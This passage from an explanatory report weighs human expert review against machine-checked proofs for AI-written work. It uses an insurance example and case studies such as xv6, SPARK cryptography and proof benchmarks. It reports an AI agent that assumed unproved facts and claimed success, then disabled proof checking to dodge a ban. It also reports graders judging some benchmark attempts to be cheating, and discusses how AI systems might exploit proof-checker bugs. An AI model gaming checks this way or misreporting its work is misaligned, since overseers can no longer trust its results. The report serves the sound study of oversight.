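Warnings about specific cases can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training, who judged six cases alongside ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score supplied by three other AI models and a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9 points).

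That is a useful gain, but the group received both kinds of information, so the trial can't separate their effects. The lights could also create the false confidence that Catalini and colleagues warn about, if the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT and give a wrong diagnosis a green light.

Another approach is to make each check easier. For code review, Jarmak recommends designing the interface so that reviewers can easily challenge whether the code is correct.

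For a court filing, this could mean showing the passage from the original case beside each quotation, so that a lawyer can compare the two in seconds. An AI-written explanation of why the case is relevant is less useful, because it gives the lawyer more text to check. Sánchez warns that such explanations can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The citations that Ahuja required reduced how much experts had to read, but that doesn't show that experts caught more of the errors.

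Reviewers could also form their own view before they see the AI's. Sánchez recommends this for doctors, as an untested proposal. The drawback is that the expert does much of the work twice. Even ordinary editing can use up the time AI was supposed to save. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, or 90 minutes for 20 patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers report that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves.

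Finally, an organisation can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. Ordinary work gives too little information, as Jarmak points out about testing AI graders: if 2% of items are defective, a sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the insurance company slipped 100 letters with known errors into the specialists' work and they caught 60, it could conclude that they probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors like those. Planted errors would also give the specialists more practice, and might keep them alert. The company would have to remove any missed errors before sending the letters.

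### What a substitute has to beat

Expert reviewers' catch rates range from 38% for missed cancers to about 88% for significant errors in speech-recognition notes, so no single rate can serve as the standard. A fair test would give the substitute and the experts the same outputs, with errors about as common and as serious as in real work. It would also count the correct outputs that each wrongly changes. If the insurance company's specialists wrongly changed 1.2% of the 98,000 correct letters, they would create about as many errors as they fixed.

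Suppose the specialists spoil no letters, and the company is considering software that catches 40% of errors and takes no human time. If the company replaced the specialists with the software, it would save 8,300 hours but send out 1,200 wrong letters instead of 800. By Lijo's break-even formula, the switch is worthwhile only if each extra error takes less than about 21 hours to deal with. A few expensive lawsuits could wipe out the saving.

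The company could also keep the specialists and run the software first. If the software catches only errors the specialists would have caught, 800 wrong letters still go out. If the two miss errors independently, the number falls to 480, and if the software catches exactly the errors the specialists miss, it falls to zero. All three figures assume that the specialists read just as carefully once they know the software has approved a letter. The eye-tracking study gives reason to doubt that assumption.

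## What does a machine-checked proof establish, and what does it leave to people?

The insurance company's hypothetical checking software caught 40% of errors. A machine-checked proof can rule out one kind of error completely, even in letters the AI hasn't written yet, but only if somebody can state precisely what counts as that kind of error.

Once there is a specification, an engineer or an AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. The proof checker accepts the proof if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, and otherwise rejects it.

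People can rely on a machine-checked proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Many people write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker called the kernel, and use programs called tactics to search for the steps. As ammkrn explains in notes on the kernel, a tactic can be as complicated as needed without adding to what people must trust, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The same is true of an AI model, because the kernel will reject its bad guesses, however many it makes. Fluent writing, which may help an error get past a human reviewer, has no effect on the kernel's check.

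The idea of accepting work from strangers in this way dates from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted to let an operating system run programs from untrusted sources inside its core. They proposed publishing a safety policy and requiring each program to come with a proof that it obeyed the policy, an approach they called proof-carrying code.

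Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) sets out the method more fully. The producer and recipient each use the program's text to work out a formula that, if true, guarantees the program is safe. The producer does the hard work of proving the formula, and the recipient only checks the proof. The recipient therefore needs to trust only its own checker and policy. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the proof will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe.

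A safe program can still be wrong. One of Necula's examples is a function that adds up the whole numbers in a list. The policy requires only that it use memory properly and return a whole number, so a function that always returned zero would pass.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the insurance company wants a program that sorts claim amounts from smallest to largest, and somebody writes this specification:

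for every input list, no number in the output is smaller than a number before it

An AI system delivers a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. A short proof shows that the output never has a number smaller than one before it, because an empty list has no numbers. The proof checker correctly accepts this proof.

The specification lacks a second condition:

for every input list and every number n, n appears as many times in the output as in the input

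Suppose the input is 300, 100, 300. The number 100 appears once in the input but never in the empty list the old program returns, so no valid proof can show that the program meets the specification.

The exact wording of the condition matters. If it said only that every number in the output must come from the input, the empty list would still pass. If it said only that the output must have the same length as the input, the program could return 0, 0, 0. If it said that the same numbers must appear in both, without counting how often each appears, the program could return 100, 300 and lose somebody's claim.

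One program that does meet both conditions starts with an empty output and takes the input numbers one at a time. It inserts each number just before the first number in the output that is at least as large, or at the end if there isn't one. The proof starts with the empty output, which is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far, namely none. Each insertion adds exactly one copy of the new number and keeps the list in order, since everything before that number is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. Both conditions therefore hold after every insertion, including the last.

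The two conditions allow only one output for each list of numbers, here 100, 300, 300, so nobody needs to read the program to know what it will return. But the specification sets no limit on how long the program may take. If the company sorts whole claims rather than just numbers, the specification also does not determine which of two £300 claims comes first.

### Three questions about a proof

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people often treat as one when they call a result verified: whether the proof follows, whether the formal statement means what people intended, and whether the result matters. In the case of the program that returns an empty list, the proof follows, but the formal statement doesn't mean what people intended and the result doesn't matter.

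Machine checking establishes only whether a proof follows logically. Whether the result matters depends on what people need. A perfect sorting program, for example, is little help to an insurance company whose problem is late payments. In mathematics, Kallel and El Louadi leave the judgement of whether a result matters to referees and the field as a whole.

Machine checking can also make it easier to overlook a bad statement. Kallel and El Louadi point out that mathematicians who read a proof line by line have to understand the objects involved, so they also notice whether the statement makes sense. When a machine checks the proof instead, someone has to check separately that the statement makes sense.

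The expert time this takes depends on how many outputs each specification covers. If the insurance company spends 16 hours reviewing a specification for its payment software, and the software makes 100,000 payments, the review takes about half a second per payment. In mathematics, each new theorem has a new statement to review, so review time grows with the number of theorems.

### Can the proof checker be wrong?

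Proof checkers are small, but they can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a false disproof in Lean of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the proof passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda. It exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, according to a post-mortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug in Lean's kernel could have been used to prove any statement.

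Such faults can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a fault in a function for cutting up text. The security firm found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

An honest author is unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by accident, because doing so required sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's usual checks. But an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might find such a route. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", it recommends that someone write the statement in a trusted environment and check the proof with the Comparator tool.

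Comparator confirms that the proof establishes that exact statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. It can also run an independent checker, which helps because disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026, slides). Kumar's proof shows that a determined author can sometimes get an invalid proof past two checkers at once. But after developers fix a bug, anyone can run all the old proofs through the repaired checker, which is much easier than asking experts to reread everything they have approved.

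### How can a valid proof mislead?

Even with a perfect checker, people can be wrong about what a proof establishes. The table lists five ways this could happen with a proof about the insurance company's payment software.

| Problem | Example | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved placeholder | The author marks a hard step as "to be proved later" | Yes |
| Added assumption | The proof takes for granted that no customer has two policies | Yes if it is an axiom. If it is a condition in the statement, software can display it but can't tell whether it is acceptable |
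| Conditions nothing satisfies | The theorem covers only claims that are both above and below £1,000 | Often |
| Wrong quantifier order | "Every payment is below some limit" instead of "some limit is above every payment" | Sometimes, if the wrong version fails a test |
| Home-made definition | "Payment" leaves out interest | It can list the definitions but can't settle whether they are right |

Although the two sentences about limits look similar, the first is true of any company, because every payment is below some larger number. The second requires a single limit for all payments. Kallel and El Louadi cite a similar slip in Flyspeck, a very careful formal proof about how densely equal balls can be packed. The intended theorem had an error term with one constant for all packings, but the version proved allowed a different constant for each packing.

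If a theorem's conditions can't all be met, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found an example while using AI to translate a handbook of mathematical formulas into Lean. The handbook listed the points where a certain function equals zero by their distance from the origin. The AI's translation assumed a list ordered by one coordinate instead, which can't exist. Lean accepted the proof, and every other method that Mei and Douglas compared accepted the translation. They caught the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement. The proof still worked, which showed that it didn't depend on the original conclusion.

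Home-made definitions are harder to check because each one may need an expert to compare it with the usual meaning. In a January 2026 discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Lean users noticed a loophole in a formal claim about smooth solutions to an equation. Its definitions allowed the region where the equation had to hold to be empty, in which case the equation would hold trivially. Standard definitions from a shared library are safer because many people have already used them. But Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 home-made definitions in the statements of ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026.

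### The arguments of 1979 and 1988

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, put it in their own words, find other proofs and use the result. They argued that formal proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody reads them, so people can't come to trust them this way. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program and gets back 20,000 lines and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer still wouldn't know how reliable the program was, or what would happen outside its limits.

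They also thought fully automatic verification was out of the question. Their other objections have held up better, but this one is now weak because AI systems write long proofs and a checker can confirm every step without a human reader.

De Millo and colleagues argued that because people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, the step from one to the other must be informal too. They also argued that a proof is valuable only if the program and the specification were derived independently. If an AI system misunderstands a request and writes both, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will show only that they agree. Real specifications are also huge and keep changing, they observed. The French national railway's payroll, for instance, used more than 3,000 pay rates.

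The paper was influential. According to Computational Complexity (2021), funding for program verification fell and people discouraged students from entering the field. A 1979 *Letter to the Editor* replied to the paper, and a later comment on that letter praises the paper's observations but rejects its conclusions. The comment says the paper compared sensible engineering with a view of verification that only the most naive advocates held.

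*Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) makes a different objection. It argues that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs the program. Verification researchers were furious and replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, that they had never aimed for an absolute guarantee.

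Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Every program meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", so it is possible to prove that a real program meets a specification. But such a specification is even weaker than the one that the empty list satisfied.

Barwise gave a more useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), comparing program verification to other applied mathematics. Engineers prove things about a mathematical model of a bridge, then use evidence to judge whether the real bridge resembles the model closely enough. The same applies to computers, whose behaviour people usually understand well enough to model closely.

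Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof, still test its speed, the code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether the interface is what they intended. Testing also matters for the software around a proved program. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes faults found in such software in 2026.

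### Does the last judgement need a human expert?

Kallel and El Louadi extend Fetzer's argument from machines to meaning. Suppose the insurance company wants software to confirm that its formal specification matches its intentions. Software can prove a match only between two formal statements, so somebody would have to write down those intentions formally. Somebody would then have to check that second statement, and so on. They conclude that the chain can end only in an unaided human judgement.

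The regress argument shows that the last judgement is informal, but not that a human has to make it. A language model also judges informally when it compares the specification with the company's request in plain English. It may make more mistakes than an expert, but that has to be measured. Experts also judge without proof, and the slip in Flyspeck shows that careful experts can get a statement wrong.

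A better reason to involve people is that only the company's staff can say what the company wants, but the person who knows may be a claims manager who can't read Lean. The manager could confirm that 300, 100, 300 should become 100, 300, 300, and the proof checker could confirm that the specification requires this. A few examples don't determine a whole specification, so somebody still has to choose good ones.

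In research mathematics, the intended meaning of a statement is spread across a field's papers, examples and habits. Kallel and El Louadi note that very few people know both a specialised field and Lean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that reviewing OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations still involved checking the Lean statement against the mathematical claim.

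The regress argument is also about certainty, but much checking is useful without providing it. Software can find many wrong specifications even though it can never show that one is right.

### Making specifications easier to review

One way to reduce the work is to restate a specification in simpler terms. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) has AI agents produce a "certificate" along with each program and proof, consisting of a simpler statement and a proof that the original specification implies it. For the sorting program, the statement might be that, if the input isn't empty, the first number in the output is the smallest number in the input. The proof checker confirms the implication, so the reader can't be led to believe something stronger than what the agents proved.

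If the simpler statement covers everything the reader needs, the reader doesn't have to understand the original. But the implication runs only from the original to the simpler statement, so a certificate can leave out something important. Its terms also need the right definitions. Hickey therefore adds a step before any programming. The person describes the goal in prose, AI agents look for gaps and contradictions, and the person answers questions about what they want. The evidence for this method is Hickey's own project. Hickey specializes in formal methods, and the project doesn't show how much reading time certificates would save other people.

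*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes automatic checks that run before anyone reads a specification. Software rejects placeholders and unverified axioms, and requires an example that satisfies the specification's conditions. A separate AI agent writes test cases from the original request, and the system proves that the specification implies them.

Another check puts bugs into the program to see whether the proof breaks. If the proof still goes through after someone changes the sorting program to return an empty list, the specification is too weak. A broken proof is less informative, because a proof written for one program can fail for another that is equally correct. Hickey estimates people would have over 90% less to review, but this is a design target rather than a measured reduction.

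Mei and Douglas have measured how well automatic checks find bad translations into Lean. One AI model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean, with any comments removed, back into English, and a judge compares the result with the original. Where possible, software also calculates both sides of a formula at sample points. Once there is a proof, software checks for signs that it is empty, as in the example with contradictory conditions.

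On three collections of labelled translations, between 1.9% and 9.2% of those that passed these checks were wrong, compared with 4.4% to 15.7% when GPT-5.5 judged each translation on its own. But the combined checks also flagged more of the translations labelled correct, between 14.7% and 45.1%, compared with 8.0% to 17.6% for GPT-5.5.

Suppose experts have 1,000 translations, 50 of them wrong, and read only the flagged ones. The table uses the detection rates from Mei and Douglas's own collection of formulas, where the combined checks flagged the largest share of correct statements.

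| Method | Statements experts read | Wrong statements that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reads everything | 1,000 | Depends on the expert |
| GPT-5.5 alone | About 210 | About 5 |
| Combined checks | About 480 | About 1 |

These rates may not hold for other work, because Mei and Douglas developed their checks on this handbook and their collection includes errors they added deliberately.

The calculations at sample points were especially good at finding problems that AI judges missed. In one collection, they flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and all 41 had real defects. Most of these were mistakes in the original English that the AI had translated faithfully. But the calculations test whether a statement is true, not whether it means the same thing as the original. A translation that covers only positive numbers can pass every calculation even if the original covers all numbers.

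Specification review remains the slower part of Mei and Douglas's project. Of the handbook's 8,833 numbered formulas, 1,142 have a complete proof in Lean, but only 641 have passed the checks on their statements.

### Does formal proof get more useful as AI improves?

Formal proof may be one of the few forms of oversight that improve as AI improves. Miranda argues that informal expert review won't keep up as models produce arguments beyond human ability. A proof checker applies the same rules to an argument whatever its length, and better models can find proofs that were once too difficult or expensive. Kleppmann points out that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Cheap AI-written proofs could make preventing bugs the less expensive option.

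This argument is strongest on whether a proof follows. A more capable model may also be better at finding bugs in a checker or gaps in a specification. If its only goal is to get a proof accepted, it could return an empty list whenever the specification allows one. As AI takes on harder problems, the specifications may involve more unfamiliar concepts and take longer to review.

The bigger objection is that most high-stakes work has no usable specification. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, likes formal verification but says that many papers substantially overstate what it can do. Kallel and El Louadi likewise expect it to cover only part of what makes a financial model or a compliance decision correct. Miranda is more optimistic, and suggests that even feelings and relationships could in principle be expressed mathematically. But even if someone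 could define a tactful letter in Lean, a person would still have to check the definition, which might take longer than reading the letters.

A proof also can't show that the facts a program receives are true. If a claims adjuster records the wrong damage to a roof, the payment will be wrong even if the software that calculates it has been proved correct. Similarly, a proved program for calculating drug doses would give the wrong dose if a nurse entered the wrong weight for a patient.

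A partial specification can still be useful. The insurance company could prove that its software applies the policy limit and adds up payments correctly, and leave specialists to judge whether each letter answers the customer's question. If specialists spend two of their five minutes per letter checking those calculations, the proof would free about 3,300 hours a year, minus the time people spend writing and reviewing the specification.

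## How much expert work has proof checking saved in software?

The 3,300 hours that proof might save the insurance company are hypothetical, but in 2026 three projects had AI agents write proofs about real programs and designs, and recorded some of the human work involved. Their rough evidence suggests that verifying software this way now takes perhaps a tenth or a twentieth of the human effort that experts need to write proofs by hand. None of the projects measured whether supervising the agents took less time than an ordinary expert review of the code.

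### The xv6 operating system kernel

An operating system's kernel (unrelated to a proof checker's kernel) is the program that starts other programs, allocates memory and controls the hardware. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small kernel of 6,657 lines of code that students modify in lab assignments.

Over 102 days, the two researchers directed AI agents that wrote most of the roughly 1.6 million lines of definitions and proofs in Rocq, a language with a proof checker similar to Lean's. The total is about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. Nobody had to read the proofs, because the checker confirmed them.

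The researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a total of 160,091 words. The median prompt had 13 words, and a typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". In the long prompts, they told an agent which concepts to build a proof around, or rejected a design it had proposed. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also paid to rent computers.

The main theorem is about what appears on the user's screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors, such as a failure to start a program because memory has run out. The theorem also covers several other commands, and files that must survive a loss of power. This short statement covers a lot of code, because the right words appear only if the kernel starts programs, manages memory, reads files and coordinates several processor cores correctly.

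But the theorem only limits what the system may print. A kernel that froze immediately would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. They also didn't prove that one program can't read another's data.

The proof relies on a formal model of the computer, which could be wrong too. The researchers ran 77 tests comparing the model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk carried out requests in order, whereas the emulated disk could reorder them. The researchers then fixed the model and the proofs that depended on it.

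The project also exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. Some could crash the kernel, and another could make a program run instructions left over from an earlier program. An ordinary review might have found some of these bugs, but people had been using and teaching this code without fixing them.

### How one theorem replaces thousands of lines of review

Each function in the kernel has its own specification. The specifications and the definitions they use total 85,030 lines, far too many to review carefully in a short project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could check them less strictly because the specifications were only steps towards the main theorem.

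Suppose one function writes a block of data to the disk, and another saves a file by calling it. The proof about saving files takes the disk function's specification as given, and a separate proof shows that the disk function meets it. If an agent makes the disk function's specification too strong, the proof about that function will fail because the function doesn't meet it. If the agent makes it too weak, the proof about saving files will fail because it needs a fact that the specification doesn't supply.

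Once the checker has joined all these proofs, the function specifications no longer appear in the result. To understand what the agents proved, a person needs to read only the definitions used in the main theorem. These are 4,627 lines long, about 5% of the length of the function specifications. They also depend on the official RISC-V processor model, which adds about 21,000 lines in Rocq, but other people maintain that model and use it for other purposes.

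This shortcut works only for properties that the main theorem covers. In xv6, a command to stop process number 0 marked an unused slot, so some later process would be killed as soon as it started. This behavior broke none of the kernel's internal safety rules. The researchers discovered it while specifying the command, because the correct description of the code was so odd. Anyone who relies on xv6 for something outside the main theorem would still need to review the specifications of the functions involved.

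People also have to check that the top-level statement is worth proving. The agents had proved a theorem meant to show that files survive a crash. But it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, rather than the disk as the crash had left it. The theorem therefore proved nothing about files saved before the crash.

The agents had recorded the problem in a design document, but it was one bullet point in a long list of technical details, and nobody had read the whole document. The researchers learned of the problem near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to file the documents away and confirm that all the work was finished, as they expected it was. The project's design notes eventually reached 165,505 lines, so people can still have too much to review even when they no longer read proofs.

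### Comparing xv6 with seL4

The usual comparison is with seL4, a kernel whose developers proved it correct largely by hand in the 2000s. Published figures for the effort differ because they count different things:

- *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on a newer operating system built on seL4, puts the engineering cost at about 12 person-years, or $350 per line of code.
- Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give 20 person-years for the original proof of correctness.
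- Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design, programming, research and new tools. It expected a repeat to take under ten.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't report their working hours, but the records allow a rough range. Typing 160,091 words at 40 words a minute takes 67 hours. If both researchers worked eight hours a day for all 102 days, they spent 1,632 hours, or slightly less than one person-year. The true figure is probably well above 67 hours, because they also had to design the proof and read the agents' reports, and because about 9% of the agent sessions are missing from the records.

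The xv6 proof took 1,632 hours, about a twentieth of the 20 person-years spent on seL4 and about a tenth of the roughly ten person-years that a repeat of seL4 might have taken. But the two projects proved different things about different kernels.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines, including generated definitions |
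| Processor cores | One | Several |
| Start-up code | Left out of the original proof | Included |
| File system | Outside the kernel | Inside the kernel |
| One program can't learn another's secrets | Proved later, with about 3.4 more person-years | Not proved |

Some of these differences make xv6 harder to verify than seL4, and others make it easier. The xv6 project also benefited from research done since 2009, including better methods for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and a detailed official model of the processor. To find out how much of the saving came from AI, somebody would have to verify xv6 by hand with the same modern tools.

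The length of the proof is an even worse guide to the work saved. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, reports that human effort on seL4 rose in proportion to the length of the proof. At seL4's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, the agents' xv6 proof would have taken more than 120 person-years. But the agents deliberately wrote long proofs, spelling out steps that a person would leave to automation, because the checker can confirm such proofs faster. When an agent later translated the whole project into Lean, the result was about half as long.

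A more important change may be in how human work grows. In seL4, proof length rose with the square of the size of the property, so doubling the property took about four times as much proof and human work. If agents write the proofs, human work might grow only as fast as the specification. That would make large systems much more practical to verify, but one kernel isn't enough to establish that human work would grow this slowly.

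### Security software in Ada/SPARK

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write software for encryption, secure connections and messaging in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. A tool called GNATprove derives "proof obligations", facts that must hold for the code to be safe or correct, and sends them to automatic solvers. GNATprove confirmed all 49,280 obligations, including 5,039 from a component that a person had written.

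That number is less impressive than it sounds, because for most modules the proofs show only that the program won't fail while running by, say, reading outside its memory or producing a number too large to store. They don't show that it encrypts correctly. Necula's safety policy had the same limitation, since it allowed a function that always returned zero. The agents did prove that some components, including the widely used encryption method AES, compute the right result, but no proof shows that any of the connection protocols is secure.

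The estimate of saved effort comes from one module, FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A junior developer needed about six weeks to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. At 40 hours a week, that is 240 hours. Philipp supervised the agent for about six hours:

240 ÷ 6 = 40 times less human time

The more conservative estimate adds time for review and for building up the instructions that taught the agent how to use SPARK. It implies about 12 hours in total:

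240 ÷ 12 = 20 times less human time

Philipp calls this single comparison "illustrative only". If an experienced developer could have done the work in three weeks, the savings would be 20-fold and 10-fold. Philipp's supervision hours are elsewhere said to include review, so it is unclear how much review the six hours already cover. But later modules reused the instructions, so counting them entirely toward FrodoKEM would understate the savings. FrodoKEM and two other modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees.

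Some errors got past every proof. One was in the agent's version of SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to another computer. The two computers must each calculate the same encryption keys by combining four values in a fixed order:

- SSH standard: hash(K, H, X, session ID)
- Agent's version: hash(K, X, H, session ID)

No specification mentioned the order, so GNATprove didn't flag the mistake. The two computers appeared to connect because the opening exchange doesn't use these keys. The mistake showed up only when the agent's program tried to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In FrodoKEM, code with an encoding error also passed the proofs and worked for the smallest setting, but standard tests for the larger settings exposed the error.

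The agent also cheated while working on another encryption scheme. When it couldn't prove some obligations, it used a command that tells GNATprove to assume a fact without proof, then reported success. A person caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent later got around the problem by switching off proof for many parts of the code. Philipp couldn't ban that setting because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately needs it. Somebody therefore has to check whether each exemption is reasonable.

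### From an application to a chip

Hickey's project covered more layers of a computer system. In five weeks, one person directed five long-running AI agents that produced application software, a compiler that turns it into processor instructions, and a chip design to run those instructions. Much of this time went to mathematics, but the agents built the computer system itself in about seven days.

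The strength of the evidence varies by layer. Lean checked proofs about the compiler and about how data moves through part of the chip. It also checked the link between some specifications and the circuit designs generated from them. Lean couldn't read the circuit files at later stages, so automatic tools checked that each version was equivalent to the one before.

Most of the chip design didn't come from Lean. The version submitted on August 10 had 902 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. Only 288 (32%) came from designs that Lean had checked, while the other 614 came from hardware code that agents wrote directly. Hickey later submitted a revised design with 1,468 flip-flops but doesn't say what share came from Lean-checked designs. The finished chip isn't due until May 2027, so nobody can test the physical device yet.

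Hickey recorded 37 hours and 21 minutes of human time during the last 4.86 days, or about 7.7 hours a day. The figure is approximate because it counts pauses of up to 20 minutes, so it includes some interruptions such as phone calls. An earlier count of 44 hours and 25 minutes mistakenly included messages between agents that the system had logged as human.

These hours can't be scaled up to the whole project, since the recording began after the agents had finished all the main mathematical theorems. There is also no estimate of how long the same work would have taken by hand. Hickey calculated a ratio for the cost of verification, but withdrew it the same day when a second run changed the answer by a factor of 52. The project shows that one specialist can direct a lot of work without reading proofs, but not how many hours this saved.

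### How often do agents finish?

All three projects produced something worth publishing, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects fail. Benchmarks are better evidence. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects, each with specifications that people had reviewed. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification.

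The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a high-effort setting, fully solved 27 of the 43 projects. Ten projects remained unsolved by any system. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications, but those it missed tended to be the hardest, so an expert who took over an unfinished project would have much more than 13% of the work left. The graders judged about 14% of GPT-5.5's failed attempts to be cheating.

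Some successful agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The specifications allowed this because, like the one for the sorting program, they set no limit on running time.

Ye and colleagues published their results in August, and newer models are much better at similar tasks. *AUTOSPEC* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested agents on 159 programs written in Rust, with human-written specifications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the programs correct, compared with 3.8% for the older Opus 4.5. On the larger programs, which averaged 289 lines, Opus 5.5 proved 50.0% correct. Some of these proofs treat decimal numbers as exact, so they don't rule out rounding errors in the real program.

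The scores come from different tests, so they can't show how much a new model would improve on the 27 projects. Time limits also affect how much agents can verify. Even 289 lines is tiny compared with xv6, which agents verified when given 102 days and help from two experts. Both benchmarks also give the agents a finished specification, so they don't test writing one, which still takes a lot of human judgement.

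### Fewer experts or rarer ones?

The people who ran these projects were unusually well qualified. Kaashoek helped write xv6, and both he and Zeldovich had worked on verified file systems. Hickey had developed a proof system as an academic. Philipp works for a security company and knew enough to switch to a more powerful proof tool when the automatic solvers got stuck. None of the projects had a control group, and the people who ran them were reporting on their own methods. Nobody knows how many similar projects people abandoned without publishing.

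Kaashoek and Zeldovich's expertise mattered most in the design. The agents wrote specifications for xv6's file system in terms of individual disk blocks, and these became so complicated that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead. Several times, an agent spent days producing intermediate results without getting closer to the goal. The researchers had to recognise this, throw the work away and describe the goal more precisely. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each.

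Knowledge of a particular proof language seems to matter less. When one researcher switched the project from Rocq to Lean, the other barely noticed, because their conversations with the agents were about ideas rather than code. Agents can also take over some of the supervision. One agent had been stuck on a proof for about two days when the researchers asked two other agents to review its plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the stuck agent finished the proof in about two hours.

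Researchers are also using AI to write specifications. In *SpecAgent*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that writes them for existing C programs. On 50 programs, its precision was 96.8% and its recall was 89.0%. Roughly, few of its specifications were wrong, and it missed about one in nine of those it should have found. Such specifications can help prove broader properties of a program. But because they describe what the code does, they could describe a mistake as if it were intended.

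For now, proof checking seems to need fewer hours from experts, but fewer people are qualified to do the work. Suppose a software company has 100 programmers who can review code, but only two who can supervise proofs. If supervising a proof takes a twentieth as long as reviewing the same code, those two can handle as much software as 40 reviewers. That would help a great deal, but it wouldn't replace the other 98 people. A twentieth is also optimistic, because the savings measured so far are relative to writing proofs, which usually takes much longer than reviewing code.

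The case for proof is strongest when the software changes often but its specification doesn't. The researchers updated the xv6 proof 26 times after changes to the code. In the 25 cases with surviving records, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the programmers had added a check that changed the specification. The insurance company might spend weeks of expert time proving that its software never pays more than the policy limit. If the rule stayed the same for years, agents could repair the proof after each software update, and the experts would need to return only when the rule changed.

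## How much expert work has proof checking saved in mathematics?

Proof checking has probably saved mathematicians most of the work of following long AI-written arguments step by step. It has saved less of the work of specification review, which in mathematics means checking that a formal statement matches the intended mathematical claim. Nobody can reliably estimate the saving because nobody seems to have published the hours spent. The xv6 and FrodoKEM projects have records of prompts or supervision time, but the evidence in mathematics is mostly file sizes, dates and reviewers' reports.

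Three releases by OpenAI in 2026 show how people's part in the checking has changed.

| | May: unit distance | August: ten results | October: local smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what confirmed the steps | Mathematicians | Lean | Lean |
| What people did before release | Checked, simplified and rewrote the proof | Prepared manuscripts with the model | Advised OpenAI on how to publish |
| Main work left for others | Writing a formal version | Reviewing the statements and explaining the proofs | Explaining the proof |

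### May: people check a short proof

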